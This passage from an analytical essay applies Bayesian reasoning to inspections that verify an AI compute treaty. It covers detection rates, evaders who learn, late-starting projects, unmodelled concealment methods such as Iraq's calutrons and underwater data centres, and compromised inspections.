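The chance that a hidden facility escapes every round is the product (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃)…, where each d is the chance that a round finds the facility if earlier rounds missed it. If d stays at 50%, this is the formula for independent rounds, and it shrinks towards zero. If d falls fast enough, the product levels off above zero. Inspectors will eventually find the facility if the sum d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + … grows without limit. If the sum is finite and no single round is certain to succeed, the facility has some chance of escaping for ever. When every d is at most one half, 1 − d lies between 4⁻ᵈ and e⁻ᵈ, so the product lies between 4⁻ˢ and e⁻ˢ, where S is the sum. The lower bound is above zero for any finite S, and the upper bound falls to zero as S grows without limit.

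Suppose the chance of detection, d, starts at 50% and falls by 30% each round, to 35%, 24.5%, 17.2% and so on. These chances add up to 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, so the chance of permanent escape is between 10% and 19%. Multiplying the chances of escaping each round gives an existing facility a 14% chance of going undetected for ten rounds and about a 13% chance of going undetected however many rounds follow. With the 10% prior, the probability of a hidden facility is about 1.5% after ten clean rounds, and it stays near 1.5% however long the inspections continue.

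The result depends heavily on how fast the evader learns. If the chance of detection, d, fell by 10% each round, the probability of a hidden project would eventually drop to 0.03%. If d fell by half each round, the probability would never go below 3.1%.

If d declines more slowly, the chance that every inspection misses can keep falling toward zero. When d runs through 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum grows without limit and the chance of n misses is 1/(n + 1). That is the same as when detectability is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across facilities and no evader learns. A verifier with only the clean results therefore can't tell whether an evader is learning or whether any facility still hidden was always hard to find. The difference matters because keeping inspection methods secret helps against an evader who learns, but not against a site that the method could never have found.

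### India's nuclear tests

In late 1995, American satellites photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Indian desert. Burr (2013), who edited a set of declassified documents on the episode, recounts that the American ambassador showed a satellite photograph of the site to an aide of Prime Minister Narasimha Rao and warned that a test would backfire. On 15 December *The New York Times* reported the suspicions, and India did not test.

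In May 1998, a new Indian government did test at Pokhran, and American intelligence agencies gave no warning. Burr writes that the Indians had learned from 1995 and earlier episodes, and had concealed their preparations far better. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for the US Congress, says only that the American protest in 1995 may have shown India what the United States could see. He adds that India took great care to avoid preparations that satellites would easily detect, and apparently kept the planning within a small circle of ministers and senior officials.

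India seems to have learned to hide its test preparations better because the Americans detected them in 1995 and told it so. A country learns little from a satellite pass that finds nothing, so the assumption that d falls after every clean round suits site visits better than remote sensing. With satellites, the verifier reveals most about its methods when it acts on a discovery, though acting may still be worthwhile. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, credits American pressure with stopping the 1995 test, but Burr thinks Rao was never going to take the final step.

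India's learning was only one cause of the surprise. According to Burr, satellite pictures could have given early warning in 1998, but nobody analysed them in time. Best says the agencies watched Pokhran regularly but not constantly. Richelson suggests that India's retreat in 1995 helped convince American analysts that it would hold back again. The agencies had also failed to predict India's first test, in 1974, and Richelson finds the official explanations for the two failures strikingly similar. So the case is good evidence that an observed government can learn what its observers see, but it can't show how much of the fall in detection came from learning.

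### Projects that start later

A clean inspection result is evidence only about the time of the search. If a government sets up a hidden facility in June, even the most thorough search in March could not have found it.

Let q be the chance that a country without a hidden facility starts one between two rounds. During the interval, the probability of a hidden facility rises from p to p + q(1 − p). A clean round then multiplies the odds by 1 − d. At first, each clean round removes more than the interval adds. The probability settles where the two effects cancel, at

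q(1 − d) / (d(1 − q)),

as long as q is smaller than d. If q is 1% and d is 50%, this is 0.005/0.495, or 1.01%. Just before each round the probability stands at q/d, which is 2%, and the clean result brings it back down to 1.01%.

The prior does not appear in this formula. A verifier who began at 90% would end up at the same 1.01% as one who began at 10%, because repeated clean inspections make an old project very unlikely, leaving mainly the chance that one started recently. Unlike the floor from a blind spot, this settled level falls when inspections improve. Raising d to 90% would lower it to 0.11%, and inspecting twice as often, so that q is about 0.5% per interval, would halve it.

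Once the estimate has settled, each new clean result only undoes the rise since the last one. Inspections are still useful, because if they stopped and no project closed down, the probability would be 10.5% ten intervals later, slightly above where the verifier started.

Veterinary scientists face the same problem when a country wants to show that its herds are free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as measuring how strongly a failure to find the disease shows that it is absent. A common method discounts old surveys by multiplying last year's probability that the herds were disease-free by one minus the chance that the disease arrived during the year, before taking this year's results into account.

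*Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants* (Baron, Vepkhvadze and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a viral disease of sheep and goats in Georgia. After an outbreak in 2016, surveys in 2019 and 2020 found no virus, but in 2024 the disease was back. Genetic sequences from the new outbreak were more like Chinese and Mongolian strains than the 2016 one, which suggests that the virus had entered the country again. The clean surveys may therefore have been correct when they were done, but they were a poor guide to 2024. The researchers had planned to use a 1% and a 5% chance of the virus entering each year, and added a 10% chance after the new outbreak.

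A study of human polio shows the ceiling on confidence most clearly. Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, estimated that Australia's monitoring had about an 8% chance each month of detecting polio if one person in 100,000 carried it. They put the chance of a new introduction at about 1 in 360 a month. With even odds at the start, the median probability that Australia was free of polio rose to 72% after one year of clean results, 96.9% after five and 97.8% after ten, and was still 97.8% after twenty. With the study's average values, the later-start formula gives a 3.1% chance that polio is present, which matches the 96.9% ceiling Watkins and colleagues calculated from averages. A second estimate of the introduction rate, about a fifth as high, raised that ceiling to 99.4%.

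A verifier therefore needs a good estimate of q, and the clean results can't provide one. *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations* shows how much can depend on it. After 22 years of surveillance, the probability that an island population was free of a bacterial infection was 96.5% if the yearly chance of introduction was 1%, but 38.9% if it was 20%. (Both figures assume that the infection, if present, would affect 1% of the koalas.)

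Old surveys for animal disease keep more of their value when the disease is unlikely to enter the country. *Concepts for risk-based surveillance in the field of veterinary medicine*, a review, describes repeat surveys that needed 60–80% fewer samples because some confidence carried over from the previous survey. This was mainly because the country imported few live animals from places with more disease. Tracking AI chips from the factory onward could help old inspections keep their value in the same way, since a government that can't get new chips would have to start a hidden project with chips it already had.

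Unlike an infection, a hidden project starts when a government decides to start it. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that states choose whether to hide a weapons programme, race openly for a bomb or hold back based on how likely they think they are to be detected. If the same is true of AI, q will rise when governments come to think detection is less likely, so a verifier can't treat q as a constant.

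Learning also makes hidden projects that start later more dangerous. A government that hosts inspections learns from them even if it has no hidden project, so a project that begins after the tenth round can use what the government learned from the first ten. The last column of this table assumes that d falls by 30% a round for both old and new projects, and that q is 1%.

| Clean rounds | Independent rounds | d falls by 30% a round | 1% chance of a later start | Both |
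|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 0.011% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 7.8% |

With both changes, the probability of a hidden facility falls through the third clean round, then rises. By the tenth round, the verifier is only slightly more confident that no hidden facility exists than before the first.

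### When a smaller facility is enough

The probability that a country has a hidden facility capable of breaking the agreement's limits can rise even if nobody there does anything, because the number of chips needed to break those limits can fall.

Koopmanschap and Barten name two trends that shrink the facilities inspectors have to find. Better algorithms lower the amount of compute needed for dangerous capabilities, so an agreement must lower its limit to keep covering them. Better chips fit the same amount of compute into a smaller building. If new chips did twice as much work per watt, for example, a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 5 megawatts instead of 10, and satellites don't reliably detect facilities that small. Training methods that tolerate slow connections have a similar effect, since they let a developer spread the work over scattered machines.

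Suppose five clean rounds have lowered the probability of a large hidden site to 0.35%. The verifier also thinks there is a 5% chance that the country has a small undeclared cluster, which the agreement doesn't forbid and the searches could not have detected. If the parties then lower the limit enough to prohibit the small cluster, the probability of a prohibited hidden site rises to 5.3%. The five clean results are still good evidence that there is no large site, but the verifier now also needs to know whether there is a small one.

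In the polio study, a close parallel, five years of clean results gave 96.9% confidence in ruling out an infection rate of one person in 100,000. The same results gave only 56.5% confidence for a rate of one in a million, barely above the 50% that Watkins and colleagues started from.

The faster the required size falls, the faster old searches lose their value. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate this rate, but they say that the urgency of better detection methods depends on it. Suppose, for illustration, that breaking the limit takes 10,000 H100-equivalents today. If that number halved every year, it would reach 1,000 in 3.3 years. If it fell by 20% a year, it would take just over ten years. With one search a year, a verifier might get three useful rounds of satellite searches in the first case and ten in the second, before facilities of the required size became too small for satellites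 to find reliably.

Some evidence stays useful for longer. A team that has walked through every room of a building has ruled out small clusters there as well as large ones, at least on that day. Old satellite pictures also show small buildings, so analysts can re-examine them if someone works out how to recognise a small facility. A verifier should therefore keep the pictures as well as the verdict.

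### What inspectors can do about it

Inspectors learn too. If they can keep d from falling below some fixed level, even a low one, the sum of the detection probabilities grows without limit, and the project's learning no longer puts a floor under the probability of a hidden facility. That probability could still fall slowly. In the running example, if d fell by 30% a round until it reached 5% and then stayed there, the probability of a hidden facility would drop below 1% after 18 clean rounds and below 0.1% after 63. Better methods also lower the level at which the estimate settles when projects can start later, and they help with the falling threshold if they can find smaller sites.

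Inspectors may not keep up with evaders. Allison and Herzog argue that in the nuclear field, commercial demand steadily improves the technology that helps concealment, while detection improves in bursts after crises. For example, inspectors gained broader powers after Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered in 1991. A long run of clean inspections includes no such crisis, so inspectors may have little reason to change their methods while evaders go on studying them. Allison and Herzog assume this difference in their model, which they present as a way to structure thinking, not as a forecast. They also allow that AI might greatly improve detection.

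Unpredictable timing is most useful against projects that start after an earlier inspection. Suppose a secret training run takes six months and inspectors come every January. A government could begin in February, finish in August and clear the site, so inspectors would have no chance of finding the run in progress. If they came on a random day each year, they would have a 50% chance of arriving during the run, and a 25% chance of finding it if they detect a working site half the time. Random timing also makes it harder to prepare a site for a visit. However, it doesn't stop the host from learning during a visit what inspectors look for, and it doesn't address the falling threshold.

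Hiding also takes money and time, which limits how an evader can use what it learns. A training run might take one inspection interval at a site where the chance of detection per round, d, is 50%. At a site a tenth of the size, the same run would take ten times as long and face ten rounds. If d there were 10% and the rounds were independent, the project would have a 35% chance of escaping detection, compared with 50% at the large site. Moving would improve its chances only if d at the smaller site were below 6.7%. The expense and delay should also discourage some governments from starting, which lowers q. But this protection weakens as the threshold falls, because a run that needs less compute finishes sooner on the same chips.

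The longer a project lasts, the more likely it is to leak. If an insider had a 5% chance of exposing a hidden project in each interval, whatever the inspectors did, the probability of a hidden project after ten clean rounds in the learning example would be 0.93% instead of 1.5%, and it would keep falling towards zero. Leaks give much less assurance about projects that start later, because a new project has had little time to leak. They would lower the settled level only from 1.01% to 0.91%. Leaks also become less likely as the threshold falls, since smaller facilities employ fewer people, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. An evader can also reduce the leak rate by telling very few people, as India's planners seem to have done in 1998.

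## Concealment methods nobody has modelled

A verifier can account for small sites, closed military bases and projects that start late in its calculation because it can describe them. But a government might also hide a facility in a way that the verifier's analysts never thought of, or considered and dismissed. The share of this unmodelled concealment, u, is the chance that a hidden facility, if there is one, relies on a method the analysis leaves out.

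Analysts can measure a known blind spot, for instance by testing satellite-image software on pictures of small data centres. They can't do the same for a concealment method nobody has modelled, because they would have to identify the method before they could test it.

### What leaving a method out does to the estimate

Suppose that inspections have no chance of finding a facility hidden in an unmodelled way. Then

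P(n misses | facility exists) = u + (1 − u) × P(n misses | facility exists and uses a listed method).

This is the blind-spot formula with u in place of b, so u sets a floor on the estimate in the same way. With a 10% prior and a u of 5%, the floor is 0.005/0.905, or 0.55%.

Leaving u out of the formula is the same as setting it to zero, which amounts to certainty that the list of concealment methods is complete. Many calculations omit u, though few analysts would claim that certainty if asked.

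The table compares the two cases, with the first round's chance of finding an existing facility still at 50%.

| Clean rounds | Probability with u = 0 | Probability with u = 5% | Part of the remaining probability due to unmodelled concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.8% | 19% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 1.7% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 0.80% | 69% |
| 10 | 0.011% | 0.56% | 99% |

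Ignoring u does little harm if the verifier stops after two rounds of inspection, but after ten rounds it makes the estimate about fifty times too low.

The assumption that inspections never find such a facility is pessimistic, since inspectors sometimes find things they weren't looking for. If each round had a 10% chance of exposing an unmodelled facility by luck, the probability that one exists would be 0.20% after ten clean rounds, and would keep falling by about a tenth with each further clean round. So u sets a floor only for searches that can't succeed by accident. This is nearly true of software that scans satellite pictures for cooling towers, but not of a team that walks through every room of a building.

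### When the analysis itself is wrong

The same reasoning applies to any argument that something is very unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider an expert report which concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. The report gives the chance of the catastrophe if its own argument is sound, and the argument might not be. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument,

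P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

In the running example, let X be the existence of a hidden facility and let A mean that the analysis covers whatever concealment method such a facility would use. If A is true, ten clean independent rounds reduce the probability of X from 10% to 0.011%. If A is false, the rounds provide no evidence and the probability stays at 10%. With a 5% chance that A is false, the probability of X is about 0.95 × 0.011% + 0.05 × 10%, or 0.51%. The exact answer is 0.56%, because ten clean results are slightly more likely when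 inspections can't find anything, which raises the chance that A is false from 5% to about 5.5%.

Ord and colleagues accept that an unnoticed flaw in an analysis could push an ordinary probability estimate in either direction. Correcting a very low estimate is more likely to raise it, they argue, since almost any alternative to a tiny probability is larger. After one clean round, an unsuspected strength in the inspections, such as an overlooked way of catching a hidden facility, could change the estimated probability that one exists as much as an unsuspected weakness could. After ten, the estimate is so low that an unsuspected strength could barely reduce it, while a weakness could still raise it.

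Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this rate as a lower bound on the share of papers with serious flaws. It probably understates how often a verifier's careful argument is flawed, because nobody was trying to make those papers come out wrong.

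Two of their historical cases show different ways a model can leave something out. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected one form of lithium that supplied most of the energy. They knew the relevant physics but included too little of it in the model. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it from within, so a more careful reading of the physics of his day would not have corrected his estimate. A verifier can make both kinds of mistake, but is much more likely to be able to correct the first.

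### The argument step by step

The case for expecting unmodelled concealment to matter more as clean results accumulate has four steps:

1. The verifier's list of concealment methods is incomplete.
2. A government hiding a facility prefers methods that are not on the list.
3. Clean results from searches for the listed methods are no evidence against the others.
4. So the others account for a growing part of whatever probability remains.

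Ruling out listed methods one by one is what philosophers call eliminative inference. *The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, a seminar handout (Konstantinou, 2022), defines it as drawing a conclusion by excluding all its competitors. It works only if the list of competitors is complete. The physicist Pierre Duhem asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" He doubted that scientists could ever know that they had listed every competitor to their own theories.

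The philosopher Kyle Stanford turned that doubt into an argument from history. He writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of, and later researchers have then come up with a very different one that the old evidence supported just as well. For example, much of the evidence that had persuaded people of Descartes's mechanics also fitted Newton's, which nobody had yet conceived. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing such alternatives too. He grants that history offers only fallible evidence for this, and several philosophers dispute the inference.

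Stanford's argument is about fundamental theories of nature and applies only partly to inspections. A hidden facility has to obey known physics. Its chips need electricity and give off heat, and someone has to buy, install and maintain them. These requirements limit the ways to hide a facility far more than anything limits the next theory of matter. But inspectors also have a problem that physicists don't, because a government with a secret to keep may pay engineers to look for gaps in the verifier's list.

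Suppose a list covers 95% of the workable ways to hide a facility. u need not be 5%, because u is a share of facilities, and a government that can guess what is on the list will prefer methods that aren't on it. The verifier can keep the list secret, but much of the research on detecting hidden compute is public. But the government has to think of an unlisted method itself, and a method may be missing from the list because it is so slow and expensive that hardly anyone would choose it.

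The third step is only partly true, as the example of the team searching every room shows. How true it is depends on whether the inspectors are looking for particular signs or searching without any specific signs in mind.

If the third step holds, the fourth follows for any u above zero. The first two steps affect only how large u is. In the table, unmodelled concealment accounts for 5% of the total probability at the start and 99% after ten clean rounds. But the total falls from 10% to 0.56%, so the growing share does not mean the inspections failed. The money for an eleventh search would be better spent on paying people to think of concealment methods missing from the list.

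### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked its reactors. According to Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, the agency appears to have met its formal targets for detecting diverted material while illicit nuclear work went on in Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya, the four best-known cases.

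After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq with much wider powers. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, a 1992 account by two of those inspectors, Davis and Kay, describes a secret programme that may have cost $5–10 billion and employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Its main route to a bomb was electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses powerful magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. The United States had used the process in the Second World War. Iraq was building a plant for 70 separators at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and eight were working when the war began. At its design output, the plant could have made enough uranium for one or two bombs a year.

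The inspectors missed all this chiefly because they had no authority to look for it. Iraq developed its separators at Tuwaitha, the declared research centre where the inspected reactors stood. Davis and Kay point out that the agency's safeguards covered declared nuclear material, not facilities as such. The agency could have called for a special inspection, but it had never done so anywhere, and there is no record of any treaty member asking for one in Iraq. Roberts adds that until the discovery, the agency read its mandate as applying only to what states declared. Anyone could have learned of this gap by reading the rules. The chance that an inspection would miss an undeclared building at Tuwaitha was close to 100%, so decades of clean results would have been almost no evidence about what was inside.

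Intelligence agencies were under no such restriction, and they missed the electromagnetic programme too. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that American analysts had discounted the process because it had been slow and inefficient in the 1940s, and that most experts expected Iraq to use centrifuges. Iraq was working on those as well. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* adds that agencies had always assumed they would spot the technology early because it was so large and used so much power. Each assumption made the other harder to correct, because analysts who think a method is obsolete have little reason to search for it, and if they also think it would be conspicuous, they will take the lack of reports as confirmation.

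Tarmiya shows what this led to. During the war, analysts saw pictures of the large site, which had its own 175-megawatt substation, and took it for a possible centrifuge or missile plant. Even after inspectors began to understand the programme, Davis and Kay recall, some experts found it hard to believe that Iraq had relied so heavily on the process. They call the failure to consider the process "a major prewar intelligence error", and they blame national agencies, the IAEA and independent experts.

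The effects of the two failures are hard to separate completely. Inspectors with the right to enter any building at Tuwaitha would probably have found the separators even if they had not expected to see them, because the magnets were enormous. Better imagination might also have helped without that access, for instance by prompting someone to ask why Iraq was buying so much relevant equipment. Davis and Kay leave open whether those purchases should have raised questions, since none of the items was subject to export controls.

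The case gives some support to the claim that evaders avoid what others are watching for. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had rejected another enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, partly because buying the supplies would attract attention. But Iraq also had practical reasons for choosing the electromagnetic process, including cheap electricity and confidence that its own engineers could master the technology. Davis and Kay do not report that anyone chose it because foreigners thought it obsolete.

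Analysts knew that the technique existed but gave it no weight, much as the Castle Bravo designers did with their lithium. Iraq started from unclassified American data. Gsponer (2001), in *Iraq's calutrons*, claims to have worked out in 1979 that Iraq had chosen the method, though by his own account he wrote this up only in 1995, four years after it had become public. Iraq had added modern electronic controls to a 1940s machine, and Davis and Kay think the failure to allow for such improvements was an important part of the error. A verifier can guard against that mistake by checking whether its reasons for dismissing a method still hold.

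### Data centres under the sea

A verifier can reduce u by examining a neglected possibility and adding it to the model. A recent example is hiding AI chips on the seabed. Companies have already put small data centres under water for commercial reasons, and people had suggested using larger ones to evade a treaty, but nobody had seriously assessed the idea until Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026). *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* examines whether a government could run a training project on 100,000 H100-equivalents under water, and whether anyone would notice.

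Hiding a large AI training cluster under water is possible in principle but unattractive, according to one analysis. Power and cooling are manageable, but large training runs need constant repairs by hand. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Under water, an operator would have to either carry out very difficult maintenance or install a lot of spare equipment. Only a wealthy state could manage this, with large costs and delays, and only if secrecy mattered more to it than efficiency.

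Teague and colleagues find that an underwater site would be hard to spot once it was running. Its construction and maintenance would be much easier to notice, because they depend on a few shipyards and specialised vessels that can be monitored with satellites and ship-tracking data. They think evading detection would be much harder on the seabed than in hidden facilities on land, but they do not rule it out and recommend that intelligence agencies keep watching for it.

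The study gives a verifier a reason to set the share of underwater facilities low and some idea of what would reveal one, both of which were missing before. It gives no detection probability, so the verifier would still have to estimate that. Suppose for illustration that neglected underwater sites had made up one percentage point of a 5% reserve. Moving them into the model would lower u to 4% and the floor from 0.55% to 0.44%. Clean results from shipyard and vessel monitoring could then reduce that one percentage point, which was not possible before anyone had connected those activities with hidden compute.

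A study like this can also raise u. If researchers had found that the seabed was an easy and practically invisible place to train AI, the verifier would have learned that its list had missed a viable concealment method. It should then have thought it more likely that the list was missing others.

### Whether a reserve makes suspicion permanent

The main objection to reserving some probability for unknown concealment methods is that no inspection can reduce that probability. A country could open every building and pass every search, and a suspicious rival could still say that a secret facility must be hidden in some way nobody has thought of. If the rival can always say this, no evidence can clear an innocent government.

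A related worry is that the argument would forbid too much. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, discusses the version known as Pascal's mugging, in which almost anything could be forbidden if tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are high enough. It answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. That doesn't settle the matter for inspections, because the probability of a hidden facility may well be tiny after a long clean record. Ord and colleagues consider whether their own argument would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it is harmless. They reply that, with no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, dropping it and not dropping it seem equally likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. Hidden compute is different, because there are plausible ways to hide it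 and governments have hidden comparable things before.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher asks sceptics about scientific theories to produce a rival explanation before expecting anyone to lose confidence in the current one. A verifier could likewise give no weight to a concealment method until someone specifies it. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to believe, and it is compatible with a 5% reserve, since a verifier with that reserve is still 99.4% confident after ten clean rounds that there is no hidden facility. But the rule fails for calculating small probabilities, because a verifier following it would have put the chance of electromagnetic enrichment in Iraq at zero for as long as nobody took the idea seriously.

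So the objection applies to only some uses of a reserve. Three restrictions would prevent misuse of the reserve, though none is sufficient alone.

**Stating u in advance.** A verifier who announces a reserve of 5% before the inspections has committed to letting ten clean results lower the probability from 10% to 0.56%, which is a large response to the evidence. Raising u afterwards because the results were clean would be an abuse of the reserve. If the verifier decided after five clean rounds that such a clever opponent deserved a reserve of 50%, the probability would jump from 0.80% back to 5.3%, and further increases could cancel any later progress. The growing share in the last column of the table doesn't justify an increase, because the formula already accounts for it. A legitimate reason to raise u would have to come from outside the clean results, such as the discovery of an unlisted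 method in another country.

However, announcing the reserve early does not stop a verifier from setting it absurdly high from the start, and a reserve of 100% makes every inspection worthless.

The reserve u should cover the kinds of concealment that have actually surprised inspectors, which rules out stories that would fit any evidence. Kyle Stanford similarly dismisses all-powerful deceivers as a threat to scientific theories, because they would threaten every other belief just as much. The reserve should also be the same for every country with similar means and opportunities, including the verifier's allies. A verifier that reserves 5% for rivals and nothing for allies needs separate evidence to justify the difference.

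Past surprises give little information about the size of u. Suppose an analyst counted Iraq as the only one of the four countries on Roberts's list whose method experts had overlooked. One case in four is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 75%. In the running example, those values of u give floors of 0.11% and 7.7%. History is a good reason not to set u to zero, but we can't use it to establish that 5% is a better estimate than 20%.

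**A verifier can reduce u when someone examines a concealment method and excludes it.** This work can lower the floor even when more inspections of the same kind can't. Ord and colleagues recommend a "red" team of devil's advocates who try to show that a risk is real, in repeated rounds of mutual criticism with the experts assessing it. A verifier could ask such a team to look for new ways to hide a facility. Several years of effort without finding a workable method would be evidence for a smaller u, which would benefit an innocent country.

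Two red teams working separately could give a rough estimate of how many concealment methods both had missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. Suppose each team lists 20 methods. If 16 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20/16, or 25. The teams have found 24 between them, so about one is missing. If only 8 appear on both, the estimated total is 50 and about 18 are missing. The estimate will be too low if the teams think alike, which is likely if they trained in the same places and read the same papers. It also covers only the number of missed methods, and a government may prefer one of those to any that the teams found.

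With these restrictions, a reserve changes in response to evidence, although slowly. The restrictions don't make it safe to act on the remaining suspicion. Newswise's *How Close Is Iraq to Getting the Bomb* (2002) reported that worries about unresolved questions in Iraq were still common among proliferation experts late that year. The nuclear programme that many feared Iraq had revived turned out not to exist.

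### Programmes that nobody discovered

Any estimate of u from past surprises can include only programmes that somebody eventually discovered. It omits those that stayed hidden, which are the most likely to have used a method nobody was looking for.

Suppose there had been 100 secret programmes, of which 80 used methods on the inspectors' list and 20 used unlisted methods. Suppose also that outsiders eventually learned of 90% of the first group and 30% of the second. A historian would then know of 78 programmes, six of which used unlisted methods, and would estimate u at 7.7% when the true figure was 20%. The size of the error depends on both discovery rates, and nobody knows the rate for unlisted methods.

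The same problem affects good track records. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds that older nuclear safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, while the strongest of the later, widely adopted systems have had "zero known major failures". This is encouraging because the later systems addressed the main weakness that Iraq had exposed, but Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violation under each of them. If a system caught all of three attempts, its true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 37%, even before allowing for attempts that nobody knows about.

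An analyst who works from famous examples may instead overstate how often surprises happen, because surprising cases attract books and inquiries. Iraq appears in almost every discussion of failed inspections, but few people write about governments caught using familiar concealment methods.

A partial remedy is to give more weight to programmes that came to light for reasons unrelated to how well their owners had hidden them. Libya announced its own programme. South Korea disclosed unreported enrichment experiments in 2004, when it accepted stricter inspections. Such cases are closer to a fair sample of hidden work than those inspectors found by looking where they expected to find it. An opposition group provided the first evidence about Iran, so that discovery didn't depend on the inspectors' list either, although it did depend on somebody talking.

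Even these cases may come to light slowly. Iraq had lost a war and had to admit inspectors with sweeping powers, yet major revelations about its old programme came only after General Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. An analyst estimating u in 1994 would have lacked that information, and an analyst estimating it today probably lacks whatever governments have recently managed to hide.

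## When an unbroken clean record casts doubt on the inspections

The calculations so far assume that inspectors might miss a facility that was too small to see or hidden in a way nobody had thought of, but would report any they found. An inspection programme can also fail as a whole, because its instruments are broken, the host is staging what inspectors see, or the people writing the reports have been bribed. An inspection is compromised if it would produce a clean report whatever was there.

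In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with diverting AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China. The manufacturer's auditors counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, as EconoTimes reports in *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, and prosecutors say that these were dummies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that one defendant has pleaded guilty to four counts and another denies the charges. If the allegations are true, the auditors could have repeated the count every week and got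 the same result, even though the real servers were gone.

### Why unanimous evidence can mislead

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that a long run of unanimous results can reduce confidence when the testing process as a whole may have failed. Its simplest example is an imaginary Roman pot dug up in Britain that is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive 70% of the time for British clay and 30% for Italian clay. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element, and those test positive 90% of the time whatever their origin.

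The first few positive results raise the probability that the pot is British, which peaks at about 95% after five. But an uncontaminated British pot tests negative 30% of the time, so it should soon produce a negative result. After twenty positives in a row, contamination is the more likely explanation, and the probability of British origin has fallen to 62%. It approaches 50% as the positives continue. Sixteen positives and four negatives would have put it at 99.3%, because a contaminated pot would rarely test negative four times.

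Gunn and colleagues' legal example is a police line-up. In the experiments they draw on, witnesses to a staged crime picked out the culprit 52% of the time, and they estimate that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect 13% of the time. Suppose 1% of line-ups are so badly run that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses and falls to 52% after thirteen. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 were this badly run, ten unanimous witnesses would be weaker evidence than three.

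A rule in ancient Jewish law fits this result: in ordinary capital cases, a Sanhedrin of 23 judges acquitted the defendant if all 23 voted to condemn. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule, that the court had to wait a day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. With error rates from research on juries and a 1% chance of biased proceedings, a unanimous vote would leave only a 59% probability of guilt. Gunn and colleagues warn that the exact figures are unlikely to be right because the judges talked to one another.

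### The same calculation for inspections

Suppose that a working inspection programme raises something ambiguous in 10% of rounds even where nothing is hidden. It might be a warehouse with odd cooling equipment, or an inventory that doesn't add up. This is the false-alarm probability f from the first calculation. Where a facility exists, 50% of rounds raise something. There is also a 1% chance, c, that the programme is compromised and never raises anything. The probability of n clean rounds is then

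(1 − c)(0.9)ⁿ + c without a facility, and

(1 − c)(0.5)ⁿ + c with one.

With the usual 10% prior, Bayes' rule gives the figures below. Like the prior, the values of f and c are illustrative, and nobody has measured either one for inspections of AI compute.

| Clean rounds | Probability of a facility if the programme certainly works | Probability of a facility with a 1% chance of compromise | Probability that the programme is compromised |
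|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
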